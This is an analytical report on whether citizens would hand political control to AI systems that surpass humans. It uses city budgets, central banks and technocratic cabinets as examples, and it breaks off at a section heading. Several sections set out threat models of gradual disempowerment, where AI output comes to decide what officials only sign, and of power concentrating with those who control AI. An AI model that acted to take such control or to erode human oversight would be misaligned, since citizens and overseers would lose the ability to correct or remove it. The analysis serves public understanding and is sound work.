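# Would people give up control of politics to AI systems that surpass humans?

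## What it would mean to give up control of politics

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already help officials draft laws, interpret statutes and forecast events. If such systems come to judge, plan and persuade better than people do, citizens and their representatives might let them make political decisions too, or they might watch the systems more closely and keep the decisions for themselves. It is hard to say which is likelier without first defining "handing politics to AI", which can describe anything from a mayor who consults a chatbot to a state with no human officials.

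Political control means the power to decide what a government does and to remove those who decide. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes democracy as a system in which the people hold political power and exercise it mainly by voting for representatives. Most citizens never set a tax rate or plan a bus route, but choose people who do, and those people pass much of the work to officials. The essay *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* analyses parliamentary democracy as a regime of delegation and accountability.

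People can let someone else decide on their behalf without losing control. They delegate the decision if they keep the means to check, overrule and dismiss whoever makes it, and abdicate if they don't. Both definitions apply equally well when a machine makes the decision.

### A ladder of roles

An AI system could hold any of five roles in a political decision, each with more power than the one before:

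1. Adviser: the system supplies forecasts or analysis, and people write and take the decision.
2. Drafter: the system writes a proposal, and people amend, adopt or reject it.
3. Decider with a human override: the system's decision takes effect unless people stop it.
4. Decider without an override: nobody can reverse a particular decision, though people can still replace the system.
5. Decider that nobody can remove.

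A city budget shows how one role differs from the next. In May 2026 Sheryl Long, the city manager of Cincinnati, Ohio, proposed a budget to close a $29.5 million general fund deficit. She combined $20.2 million in cuts with $17.2 million in new revenue, according to WVXU's *City manager proposes budget with $20M in cuts, 15% increase for CPD* (2026). Mayor Aftab Pureval then made changes that included adding $1 million for an art and light festival. The city council received the draft, scheduled a public hearing for June 1, and had until the end of June to pass a final version. WCPO's *Vacancy savings, infrastructure spending shape Cincinnati’s proposed 2027 budget* put the total at more than $1.8 billion. The budget involved small, concrete choices, such as leaving vacant posts unfilled, opening the public pools a week later, and delaying a class of fire recruits although the council had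 asked for classes to run on schedule.

An AI system that only gave advice would fit into this process without changing anyone's powers. Cincinnati already used attendance data to decide which recreation centres should lose hours, and an AI system could add a forecast of what each cut would save. Governments do buy such advice. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a forecasting startup, has worked for the British government. The weak point is that people have to check the system's work. In CBS News' *Mayor Johnson says Dallas doesn't "have a revenue problem"*, Mayor Eric Johnson said that AI could read the documents that bidders for city contracts submit, with people checking the work, and that AI would help the city to employ fewer people. A city that uses AI this way while cutting staff may be left with too few people who know enough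 to check it.

At least one elected official has already used AI as a drafter. In June 2026 Mike Norris, the mayor of Palm Coast, Florida, emailed his city manager and city attorney an "austerity resolution" that he acknowledged drafting with AI. FlaglerLive's *Palm Coast Mayor's Radical 'Austerity' Plan* reported that the text proposed merging finance with procurement, which already share a department, and introducing a stormwater fee that the city already charges. Norris himself called it a "shell" and warned of such mistakes. Theresa Pontieri, a council member, refused to support it, and FlaglerLive's *Palm Coast Council's Pontieri* printed her reasons. Many were factual corrections, but she also objected to dropping festivals and arts grants and to switching off street lights between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Elected people still made the decision, as delegation requires. Yet even a poor draft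 shaped the argument, since Pontieri spent her speech answering it item by item, and a good draft would shape it more and meet less resistance.

Suppose Cincinnati changed its rules so that a budget written by an AI system took effect on July 1 unless the council voted it down. The council would formally keep every means of control, but its ability to use them would depend on having time and information from sources other than the system. In *On Democracy*, a standard introduction to the subject, the political scientist Robert Dahl (2015) counts alternative sources of information among the institutions that a large democracy needs, and insists that they must actually exist outside the government's control. If the council could test the system's budget only by asking the same system, it could still vote the budget down, but it would have no good grounds for doing so.

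People begin to give up control when they can no longer override the system's individual decisions. If the system closed the recreation centres, the council could replace the system before the next budget, but it could not reopen the centres that year. Legislatures accept a similar limit when they make a central bank independent. They leave each interest-rate decision to the bank but keep the power to rewrite its statute. Losing the override therefore does not end political control by itself. How much it matters depends on how much harm a single decision can do before the next chance to replace the decision-maker.

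In the most extreme case, the city can no longer remove the system, and abdication is complete. A charter could forbid the council to replace it. It seems more likely that the city would still have the legal right to dismiss the system but be unable to do so, because it had let its budget staff go years before and nobody left could run the finances without the system.

### Formal transfer, de facto transfer and algocracy

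The last example depends on the difference between transferring control in law and in practice. A formal transfer is a law, vote or appointment that gives an AI system authority to decide. In a de facto transfer, humans still hold office and sign the decisions, but the AI's output determines what is decided. A de facto transfer can be complete without any formal transfer. Cincinnati's council could pass an AI-drafted budget by recorded vote every June, after a public hearing, and have no more influence over its contents than the members of the public watching.

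But the council might still have plenty of control. *Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) starts from the observation that legislatures around the world delegate policy to experts and then accept the experts' proposals without question or amendment. Many scholars take this as evidence that elected representatives have lost control because policy is complex. But a council may also approve a draft unchanged because the drafter knew what the council wanted and wrote it. The vote looks the same in both cases, so a better test is whether the council would have noticed a bad draft and stopped it. Pontieri noticed because she knew how the city's funds worked.

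Long before AI, political scientists argued about whether delegating to human experts means giving up control. *The Logic of Delegation*, by Kiewiet and McCubbins, disputes the conventional view that delegation by the parties in the US Congress leads to abdication, which the publisher's summary describes as happening "usually by degrees, sometimes precipitously, but always completely". *Representation or abdication?* (Lupia and McCubbins 2000) gives two reasons for this pessimism: people who delegate often have interests that conflict with their agents' interests, and they lack information about their agents. The article rejects the conclusion that these problems turn delegation into abdication, and its subtitle points to the institutions that citizens use to make delegation succeed. It is unclear whether such institutions would work with an agent far more capable than its overseers. *Delegation*,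 a chapter on formal models, describes the legislature as facing a trade-off between the agent's expertise and the agent's preferences. An AI system that surpasses humans would offer more expertise without bringing its preferences any closer to the legislature's, and it would widen the information gap between them.

Formal transfers of control are easy to count because someone has to pass a law, but de facto transfers are harder to count. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, December 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write that people are already governed "with" AI, though full government by AI is not coming soon. They mention a law written entirely by AI that passed in Brazil in 2023, and say that twenty percent of US state legislative staff reported using AI by the end of 2024. Most of this, they say, happened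 without public notice or consent. A judge who consults a chatbot may have no duty to disclose it. None of these examples shows that AI output settled a decision against the better judgement of the person who signed it, but they do show that an outsider would struggle to find out if it had.

Algocracy is a political system in which algorithms make the binding decisions. In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Lechterman imagines a strong version in which the ruler has access to data on what citizens want but follows its own judgement about justice and the common good. An earlier form of this idea is guardianship, the doctrine that the people best qualified to rule should do so. Dahl (1989) discusses it in *Democracy and its critics* among the positions opposed to democracy. Lechterman notes in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) that few have argued outright for a total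 handover to AI.

An algocracy would need people to accept its decisions, including those they dislike, and people can accept decisions for different reasons. With input legitimacy, they accept a decision because of who had a say in it. Cincinnati's voters, for example, elected the council and could speak at its hearing. With throughput legitimacy, they accept it because of how officials reached it, for instance in public and with reasons that anyone could read. With output legitimacy, they accept it because of what it achieved, which in Cincinnati meant that the deficit closed and the pools opened. A highly capable AI system has its best claim to output legitimacy. Its claim to input legitimacy is weak, and a referendum would only partly repair it, since voters would have had a say in the transfer but not in the decisions that followed.

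### What "surpassing humans" covers

Political work takes several abilities, and the most important here are forecasting, drafting, persuading and weighing values. An AI system can be far better than people at one and worse at another.

AI has improved fastest at forecasting. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants estimate the probability of events such as new limits on data-centre building or changes in the price of oil. The winner's developer worked alone and estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars, so a city could afford to do the same. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs the cup, had described humans as still ahead and projected that AI would pass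 its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In its spring tournament, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the best bots on 99 shared questions, but by only 1.25 points on average, which could be due to chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

The cup is limited evidence because its entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world and its questions resolve within four months. ForecastBench is a stricter test, comparing AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from that group. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells human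 forecasts, so it has an interest in raising this objection, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new human round for the autumn. It is fair to read the results as showing rough parity on short-range questions, but not yet clear superiority.

A council mostly needs answers to conditional questions, such as "If we delay the recruit class, how much overtime will that save?", because budgets consist of those. An ordinary question would be "Will the city overspend on fire service overtime next year?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the top superforecasters. Conditional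 forecasts can also mislead about causes. A city might delay its recruits because money is already short, and the delay would then coincide with other problems it didn't cause.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems out-argued champion debaters in text conversation, but the advantage vanished once the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length. It is harder to compare AI systems with humans at drafting. The Palm Coast resolution was poor, but several of its errors came from missing local facts, and a system with access to the city's accounts would probably avoid them. Holding office also involves more than producing text. Lechterman's list of an elected official's duties includes bargaining with colleagues, managing staff and meeting the people a policy affects.

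Nobody knows how to score value judgments the way forecasts are scored, by waiting for the outcome and seeing which came closest. Suppose a system predicted perfectly what Cincinnati would save by opening its pools a week late, and how many children would miss a swim. The council would still have to decide whether the saving was worth the missed swims, and no later event would prove it right or wrong. One reply is that AI could infer the answer from data about what citizens do. Lechterman doubts this, because what people click on and buy may correlate only weakly with what they want on reflection, and some of what they want is unreasonable. Similarly, attendance figures for a recreation centre show how many people used it but not how much it mattered to them.

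A sufficiently advanced system might also weigh values better than people do, but citizens who disagree about what good weighing looks like would have no shared test to confirm it. They would have to take it on trust, and those whose priorities the system ranked low would be the most likely to refuse. Pontieri's complaint about the festivals was of this kind, and more accurate accounts would not have answered it.

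### Three separate questions

Whether people would choose to give an AI system control of politics, by electing it, appointing it or writing it into law, is a different question from whether control could pass to AI systems without such a choice, as officials come to sign what they can no longer check. The answers can differ because a majority could reject every formal transfer put to it and still lose control in practice. The thesis of gradual disempowerment addresses the second question. It holds that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing human participation.

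Whether public attention would prevent a transfer of political control to AI depends a good deal on the form the transfer takes. A proposal to make an AI system mayor would fill the council chamber, but a contract for budgeting software might pass with nobody in the gallery, even though it could transfer more power.

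## Arguments that people would hand political power to machines

People might let AI systems rule because the systems make better decisions than politicians, or because people are tired of politicians. They might also lose power without choosing to, if competing governments stop needing their citizens. Each argument has premises that could be false and implies something that people could observe.

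### Competence

The competence argument has three premises:

1. AI systems will reliably make better political decisions than elected people do.
2. People should want the better decision, since they have to live with the result.
3. People will notice the difference and act on it.

Anyone who accepts all three should expect voters to hand power to AI systems. Keeping humans in charge would mean putting up with worse schools and longer hospital queues, and only the people in power would benefit.

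Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, come close to the first two premises, at least for public administration. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Such a system would beat officials on scale, cost and quality, and they write that good governance "would essentially demand widespread automation". One of their examples is the US tax authority, which often audits people who claim a tax credit for low earners, and this disproportionately affects Black single mothers. This is partly because its software can only open cases on simple returns. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich and ignore trivial mistakes in simple ones.

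A better system would find more tax evasion per audit, but it would not settle how many audits should fall on millionaires or how much distress among poor families is acceptable to recover the money. Parties fight elections over questions like these. Because voters disagree about goals, they want more from a government than skill at achieving them.

A defender of machine rule could argue that AI might work out what the public as a whole wants. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, doubt that the public has a collective will independent of the method used to find it. An opinion poll treats a small random sample as representative of the public. Platforms such as Pol.is, where participants write statements and vote on each other's, favour statements that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common. Suppose 60 percent of a city badly wants more police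 and the rest are strongly against, while almost everyone mildly likes better street lighting. A poll of people's first priorities would put police at the top, a search for common ground would put lighting there, and neither result would be wrong. An AI system that turned "the will of the people" into binding decisions would have to choose a method, and in a case like this that choice would decide which policy won. Revel and Pénigaud therefore accept AI summaries of opinion as a guide but warn against making them binding.

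*AI Has a Democracy Problem* adds that people form their preferences in the course of governing, rather than simply arriving with them. Someone may change her mind about closing a pool after hearing at a public meeting what it would do to her neighbours, and the preferences a system had calculated for her the day before would then be wrong.

Much of politics concerns means, so the competence argument still applies to some decisions even when people disagree about ends. Where voters share a goal, such as getting ambulances to arrive quickly, and can measure progress towards it, the argument remains largely persuasive.

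The economist Pierre Lemieux has a different objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed about ends. Writing for Econlib in October 2024, he grants that a robot government would probably control its budget better than present governments do, and that a typical individual has no influence on the state now. But he thinks an AI government could hardly replicate the main advantage of democracy, which is that people can throw out rulers who harm a large majority of them. Voters can use this power without knowing the right policy, because they only need to notice that things have gone badly. It also works against rulers whose intentions nobody can read, as would be the case with an AI system.

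Lemieux mentions that people could perhaps unplug the machine. But that would leave them with no government, whereas an election replaces one government with another that has been preparing to take over. One solution could be for rival AI systems to stand for election every four years. Voters would then keep the power to dismiss, so the arrangement would count as delegation. The competence argument would then support letting machines decide, but not making them irremovable. The rivals would have to differ, though, because if they all ran on the same underlying model, voters could dismiss one copy and get another. Bullock and colleagues raise a related worry that if government agencies share a model, the same harmful decision could appear in all of them at once.

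Lemieux also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices carry more of the information scattered among millions of people than political processes do. A central planner can't collect all this information, because some of it exists only once people decide what to buy and what to go without. Lemieux also relied on the AI scientist Yann LeCun's remark that AI was dumber than a cat, which has aged badly, but Hayek's argument doesn't depend on the planner being unintelligent.

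This is still a weak reply to the competence argument, because it applies equally to human planners. It supports leaving decisions to markets rather than to any kind of government. An AI system might also know more than a ministry. Bullock and colleagues expect real-time analysis of large data streams to let states see society in far more detail, although people could use their own AI to hide what they are doing.

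The last objection is that a black box can't give citizens rules they can check. Someone who receives a tax demand can read the law and see whether the official applied it correctly. If a neural network set the amount by weighing thousands of factors, there may be no rule to read. Bullock and colleagues describe two partial remedies. Researchers can try to trace which parts of a network produce which outputs, but this work is at an early stage. They can also have a model write out its reasoning, but nobody is sure how faithfully such accounts reflect what the model did. Courts can't see inside a minister's head either, but they can make the minister act under a published rule and give reasons that a judge can test. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, goes further and argues that even a perfectly explained decision is imposed on people who have no way to contest it.

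This objection is strongest when an AI system decides case by case. If the system instead drafted a clear statute for officials to apply, citizens would have a rule to check, which might be better than the one the legislature would have written.

If people hand power to AI because it is more competent, they should do so first in fields where voters agree on the goal and can see the results. Acceptance should rise as the system's record improves and drop after a conspicuous failure. People who know the record best should be the most willing to hand over power, but many others may never look at it, since one vote is too unlikely to matter for that to be worth the effort. The argument would be much weaker if people kept refusing AI decisions in fields where they agreed that the AI did better.

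### Weariness with politics

People could also want machines to rule without believing that machines are especially clever. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse used a national survey and focus groups to argue that many Americans do not want more say in politics. These people dislike watching politicians argue and bargain. They think sensible people mostly agree about goals, so they take the arguing as a sign that politicians are serving themselves or special interests. They would rather leave decisions to people who have nothing to gain from them. They want democratic procedures to exist in case they need them, but they don't want to see them in daily use.

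People who want disinterested decision-makers should welcome AI, because a machine has no career to advance and no donors to repay. Sorota thinks existing institutions have prepared people to defer to AI through a "paradigm of deference". Citizens vote every few years while officials, regulators and central banks make the daily decisions, and AI fits easily into that arrangement. A statistical model also feels less biased than a person.

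The argument's weak premise is that an AI system would be disinterested. It has no donors, but the company that makes it has shareholders and customers, and somebody has to choose the system's goals. If people like machine rule because they think nobody profits from it, they should like it less once they learn that somebody does. Stealth democrats also want to be able to step in. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found that people will get involved, reluctantly, to stop self-interested politicians from taking advantage of them. This supports the view that people would delegate power to a machine, but not that they would give up the ability to take it back.

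Surveys can measure whether this wish for neutral decision-makers extends to AI, but the history of central banks and cabinets of experts shows what people did when they got such decision-makers.

Central banks have kept their power for a long time. In May 1997, five days after his party won the British general election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Parliament made the change law the following year. The government still sets the inflation target, and the Treasury can give the Bank orders in extreme circumstances. No later government has reversed the change, even though inflation passed 11 percent in 2022.

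Voters can keep some control over an independent decision-maker, as they have in New Zealand, which made its central bank independent in 1989. A Labour-led government added employment to the bank's objectives in 2018, and a National-led government removed it in 2023. Both changes followed ordinary changes of government, and the bank kept setting interest rates throughout. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan took back control more forcefully. He wanted lower interest rates and dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Inflation passed 80 percent in 2022.

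These banks had a narrow task and, in most cases, a goal that anyone could check against a published figure. That they have lasted a long time doesn't show that the public is enthusiastic about rule by experts. British voters never voted on the question, and most probably gave it little thought.

Cabinets of experts have had much broader tasks but have held power for much less time. In November 2011, as Italy's borrowing costs climbed, Silvio Berlusconi resigned as prime minister and the economist Mario Monti formed a government without party politicians. The Chamber of Deputies backed him by 556 votes to 61. His government raised pension ages and taxed main homes. Berlusconi's party withdrew its support in December 2012. The coalition Monti led in the February 2013 election won about a tenth of the vote, and the next government scrapped the tax on most main homes.

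In Greece, the former central banker Lucas Papademos led a coalition for six months from November 2011. The two main parties behind him had together won 77 percent of the vote in 2009 but won only 32 percent in May 2012. Any government would have lost votes during Greece's debt crisis, so it is hard to say how much of this collapse came from handing the premiership to an expert.

Italy tried again in February 2021 with Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Nearly every large party joined his government, which lasted 20 months. Brothers of Italy, which had won 4 percent of the vote in 2018, stayed out. It won 26 percent in 2022 and led the next government. Draghi stayed popular, so the result was not simply a rejection of the expert, but the party that had refused to support him gained the most.

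In each case the country's president appointed the expert during an emergency, and parliament backed the new government in a confidence vote. Parties and voters later took power back through the usual political process. Sorota interprets contemporary populism as resentment of decision-makers who never have to face the people they decide for. This fits Italy and Greece fairly well but central banks less well, perhaps because people can tell who raised their pension age more easily than who gained and lost from a change in interest rates.

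If the weariness argument is right, AI would gain office after a scandal or in a deadlock, by agreement among politicians and without much popular demand. Support would be highest among the people most disgusted with politicians, whatever they think of AI's abilities. If the precedents are a guide, a machine with one measurable task could keep it for decades, while a machine with the powers of a cabinet would have difficulty staying in power after the next election. But the ministries could carry on with the same staff after Monti left office. If AI had also replaced those staff, voters could not remove an AI cabinet so easily.

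### Competition between governments

The competition argument doesn't depend on people choosing to give up control. Its best-known version is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts it with older accounts of AI catastrophe, in which AI systems rapidly seize control. In the gradual version, they don't need to seize control. Governments listen to citizens partly because the law makes them hold elections, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff offices. The argument is that AI could remove that need, leaving governments with only the legal requirement to hold elections as a reason to listen.

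For the state, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and companies that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so governments raise less from workers and more from AI companies and their owners.
3. Government offices, police forces and armies automate for the same reasons. Strikes and refusals to obey orders lose their force.
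4. Governments now lose little by displeasing citizens and a great deal by displeasing the companies that fund them.
5. Laws and budgets become so complicated that people can follow them only with the help of AI, which makes it harder to object.
6. Any government that holds back falls behind its rivals, so leaders carry on even if they can see where this is going.

The change in taxation would be very large. In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that money came from people's work.

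*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, compares the result to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and needs little labour from its citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for public services and many government jobs. The Gulf states are still a useful comparison because their rulers provide for citizens materially but give them little say over who rules. A state that no longer needed its people might likewise treat them well but ignore their opinions.

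Norway is a harder case for the theory because it became rich from oil and stayed democratic. It already had a strong parliament and established parties when it made its first big oil discovery in 1969. If it matters that these institutions came before the oil, existing democracies have an advantage that the Gulf states lacked. It would also make sense to tax AI early, as *Position* recommends, before governments lose their reason to care what happens to citizens.

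Some historical evidence links labour to political power. Bullock and colleagues cite van Noort, who argues that a larger share of employment in manufacturing made democracy more likely because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If factory work helped people to win political power, losing work could weaken their hold on it. But van Noort's argument is about how people gained power, so applying it to how they might lose power is an inference.

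Politicians could lose control along with voters. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how this might happen inside a government, as AI systems come to determine which problems officials report to their superiors, what background information decision-makers receive, and what first drafts contain. The ruler keeps a ceremonial role while real control passes to the administrative system. The paper gives the example of an automated scheme that collected debts from welfare recipients and whose harms stayed hidden from the cabinet for years.

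People can hold an office long after it has lost its power. Every act of Parliament still needs the British monarch's approval, and no law has taken away the right to refuse, but the last refusal was in 1708. The monarch's power went to politicians who had to answer to voters, or later came to. The competition argument does not guarantee that AI systems that gained power would have to answer to voters.

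Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours in more detail how elections could continue but matter little. In her scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates, increasingly with biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the best handouts. Voters are getting richer and go along with it. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everybody else believes.

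Zershaaneh Qureshi, interviewing Hadshar, asked why anyone in a country like the United States would agree to give up political rights that people had spent decades winning. Hadshar replied that she didn't really expect the vote to be rolled back there. She thinks citizens would lose the leverage behind the vote. Anyone who wants to stage a coup or run a giant company today needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. With enough AI labour, a small group could do either without their help.

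In her scenario, power goes to the people who control the AI systems, not to the systems themselves. An ordinary voter might not notice much difference, but a remedy would have to address who owns the systems as well as what they do. Hadshar also sees a possible opposite effect, in which AI tools make it easier for large numbers of people to coordinate. A majority that could organise quickly might be stronger than past majorities.

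### Doubts about gradual disempowerment

The blog post *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that democracy would be fragile if it no longer needed its voters, but it also points out that baby boomers have great political power without jobs. They vote, and many own property. However, retired people live among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire one day. No country has tried running a democracy in which almost nobody works, so the example of retirees doesn't show that a whole population could keep its power without working.

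*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that these scenarios still rely on AI being misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims people didn't intend. It finds them much less worrying than AI that seeks power. If everyone had a faithful AI adviser, the advisers could warn people while there was still time to act. This is a good reply to scenarios in which people fail to notice what is happening, but it is weaker against one in which AI systems faithfully serve institutions. For example, a finance ministry could ask its AI system to keep the largest taxpayers happy, and the system could do exactly that.

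*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents, expects humans to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters and their representatives could, for instance, ban AI from critical sectors or license AI-run firms according to their record. That seems right for the early steps, while wages still fund the state and workers can still strike. Later on, it depends on votes still deciding what the government does, which they would not if the competition argument is right. The two positions may be compatible if voters have a limited time to act, in which case the disagreement is about whether they would act in time.

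*Why do we need social singularity?* also observes that the gradual accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while employers still needed people for a third of all jobs, those people would keep a good deal of bargaining power. Hadshar accepts this, and said in December 2025 that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power.

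It is also hard to say how much control citizens have to lose. Courts, wealthy interests and slow legislatures already keep majorities from getting many of the things they want, and a decline caused by AI would have to be distinguished from these existing limits.

If the competition argument is right, the share of tax revenue that comes from work should fall first. Government policy should then follow public opinion less closely, even where turnout and election law have not changed, and this should happen earliest in the most automated countries. The argument would be wrong if governments kept answering to voters for decades after most work had disappeared. Nobody can run that test yet, because every democracy still depends heavily on workers.

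### The narrow corridor

Gradual disempowerment makes the state stronger relative to its citizens, but Bullock and colleagues think AI could also make the state too weak. They use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", which holds that liberty survives only where the powers of state and society roughly balance. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses people's freedoms, while one that is too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect rights.

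AI could strengthen the state by making it easier to watch people. In 2022, pressure from US regulators led Tesla to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this and police officers usually overlook it, but software leaves a record of every instance. A state that could watch people as closely could punish every breach of laws that legislators never expected anyone to enforce in full. Bullock and colleagues also worry that automated agencies would leave decisions to very few people. Fewer officials would then be able to refuse an improper order.

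The state would weaken if AI spread faster among citizens and companies than within government. People could use AI to build financial arrangements that tax inspectors can't untangle, and organisations made up largely of AI agents could outcompete public bodies. A parliament could keep all its formal powers but control less and less of what happened in the country, even though nobody had handed politics to a machine.

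Bullock and colleagues argue that AI could leave the state too strong, too weak or about right, and that the direction depends on who adopts AI faster. Without that condition, the theory could explain almost any outcome. If governments adopt AI faster, surveillance should increase and enforcement should become stricter. If everyone else does, tax compliance should fall and private services should replace public ones. Both could happen in one country, with extensive police surveillance alongside weak tax enforcement.

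Bullock and colleagues take some encouragement from the early twentieth century, when democracies adjusted to industrialisation with social security and collective bargaining. But governments made those concessions to workers who could stop the factories. If automation strips labour of its value, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, citizens who wanted a similar settlement for AI would have to win it before that happened or with less leverage afterwards.

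## The argument that citizens would pay closer attention instead

If citizens must win a settlement while they still have leverage, they need to notice in time that they are losing control. Many people think they obviously would. *AI risk and the rational voter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how people commonly react to warnings about AI with disbelief that anyone would let a catastrophe happen when everybody has an interest in avoiding it. Applied to politics, the argument is that people would watch AI more closely as it improved, and so would not give away their government.

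The argument has four premises:

1. More capable AI raises the stakes of political decisions about AI.
2. Higher stakes make voters pay more attention to those decisions.
3. Politicians compete for the votes of people who are paying attention.
4. Voters who are paying attention refuse to abdicate.

If all four are true, citizens might still delegate a great deal to AI systems, but they would not abdicate.

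This report reconstructs the full argument from defenders who each argue for only part of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* supports the two premises about stakes and attention. It predicts that AI will cause disruptions that are "deeply personal for voters" and that the hardship will produce a political backlash. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies similar reasoning to the loss of control itself. It argues that people could study the loss as it happened, because it would be gradual, and that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a very strong incentive to stop it.

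Leicht's *Seductive Salience* describes the premise about politicians as the common view among people who campaign on AI policy. They expect public concern to attract politicians, who will then make policy according to what the public thinks. Leicht himself disagrees. The data scientist Rachel Lomasky comes closest to the last premise in Kritik Bakış's *AGI* (2025), where she says that people are "notoriously reluctant to turn their affairs over". She doesn't claim that paying attention makes them reluctant, so that link is a reconstruction too.

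### What one voter gains from paying attention

A decision can matter enormously to a country without giving any one citizen a good reason to study it. The economist Anthony Downs made this point in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). *The Politics of Attention* (2018) reduces his thesis to two claims, that paying attention takes time and effort and that people allocate their attention rationally. A voter who studies the candidates has to do all the studying herself but almost never changes who wins. She can therefore reasonably stay uninformed, even about things that matter to her a great deal, which is known as rational ignorance.

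An example with illustrative numbers makes it easier to see when higher stakes would change her mind. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. A voter could spend ten hours studying the candidates' AI policies, and she values that time at $200. There is a 10% chance that studying would move her vote from the worse candidate to the better one. Her expected gain is

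p × q × (s + a × N × s)

where p is the chance that her vote decides the election, q is the chance that studying corrects her vote, s is the stake per person, N is the number of other people, and a is how much she values a dollar for someone else compared with a dollar for herself.

A purely selfish voter gains a thousandth of a cent from studying. A voter who values others at 1% of herself gains about $30, because she also counts the tiny chance of helping 300 million people. Both gains are less than the $200 cost of studying, so neither voter should study. If the stakes rise tenfold, the less selfish voter gains $300 and should study. She should also study if the stakes stay the same but AI help cuts the cost to $10.

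The premise that higher stakes draw attention therefore depends on people caring at least a little about strangers. The stake would have to reach $20 billion per person before ten hours of study were worth a selfish voter's time. Even if she valued her life at $10 million and it depended on the election, studying would be worth ten cents to her.

The results for the less selfish voter are also sensitive to the chance of casting the deciding vote. The legal scholar Ilya Somin puts it at about 1 in 60 million for a US presidential race, in an essay excerpted in The Living Library's *Democracy and Political Ignorance*. With that figure, higher stakes or cheaper study would no longer be enough alone, and she would need both:

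| Voter who values others at 1% of herself | Gain at 1 in 10 million | Gain at 1 in 60 million | Cost of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stakes, no AI help | $30 | $5 | $200 |
| Tenfold stakes | $300 | $50 | $200 |
| AI help | $30 | $5 | $10 |
| Tenfold stakes and AI help | $300 | $50 | $10 |

In this calculation, the benefit of learning about AI depends on how much the candidates differ on it. If both candidates for mayor would buy the same budgeting software, a voter gains nothing by studying it, however much power it would have. Voters may therefore have little reason to learn about AI policy until parties disagree about it, which parties may have little reason to do until voters care.

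The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman has a deeper objection to the whole approach. In Cato Unbound's *Three Concluding Points on Rational Ignorance* (2013), he points out that people who bother to vote must think they already know which party would do more good. If so, they stop learning because they think they know enough, not because they have decided that learning more isn't worth the effort. In the example, such a voter would put the chance that studying would correct her vote near zero, so raising the stakes or making study easier wouldn't persuade her to do it.

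Past evidence partly supports Friedman. In Cato Unbound's *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013), Somin cites a 2006 survey in which only 42 percent of Americans could name the three branches of the federal government. He notes that political knowledge has barely risen in decades, although people have become more educated and the internet has made information much easier to get. AI might help more than the internet did, because the internet mostly made documents easier to find, and voters still had to read and understand them. An AI system could tell a voter which lines of a budget affect her street, though she would still have to be interested enough to want to know.

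People follow politics for reasons other than casting a better vote. Some enjoy it, as others enjoy football, and AI is more interesting than most policy. Many workers also have a personal reason to learn about AI, since it could change or end their jobs. These motives are probably the best reply to Downs, but they lead people to follow whatever interests or threatens them. A payroll clerk who follows AI closely to protect her job may never look at how the city council drafts its budget.

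Attention doesn't necessarily make people better informed, either. *AI risk and the rational voter* draws on the economist Bryan Caplan's idea of "rational irrationality". A false political belief does the individual voter almost no harm, so she can believe whatever feels best. She might enjoy thinking that AI is a scam, or that it will solve everything, and neither belief would help her notice a transfer of control. Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, observes that caring a lot about AI no longer goes together with knowing a lot about it.

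### Attention that comes through AI

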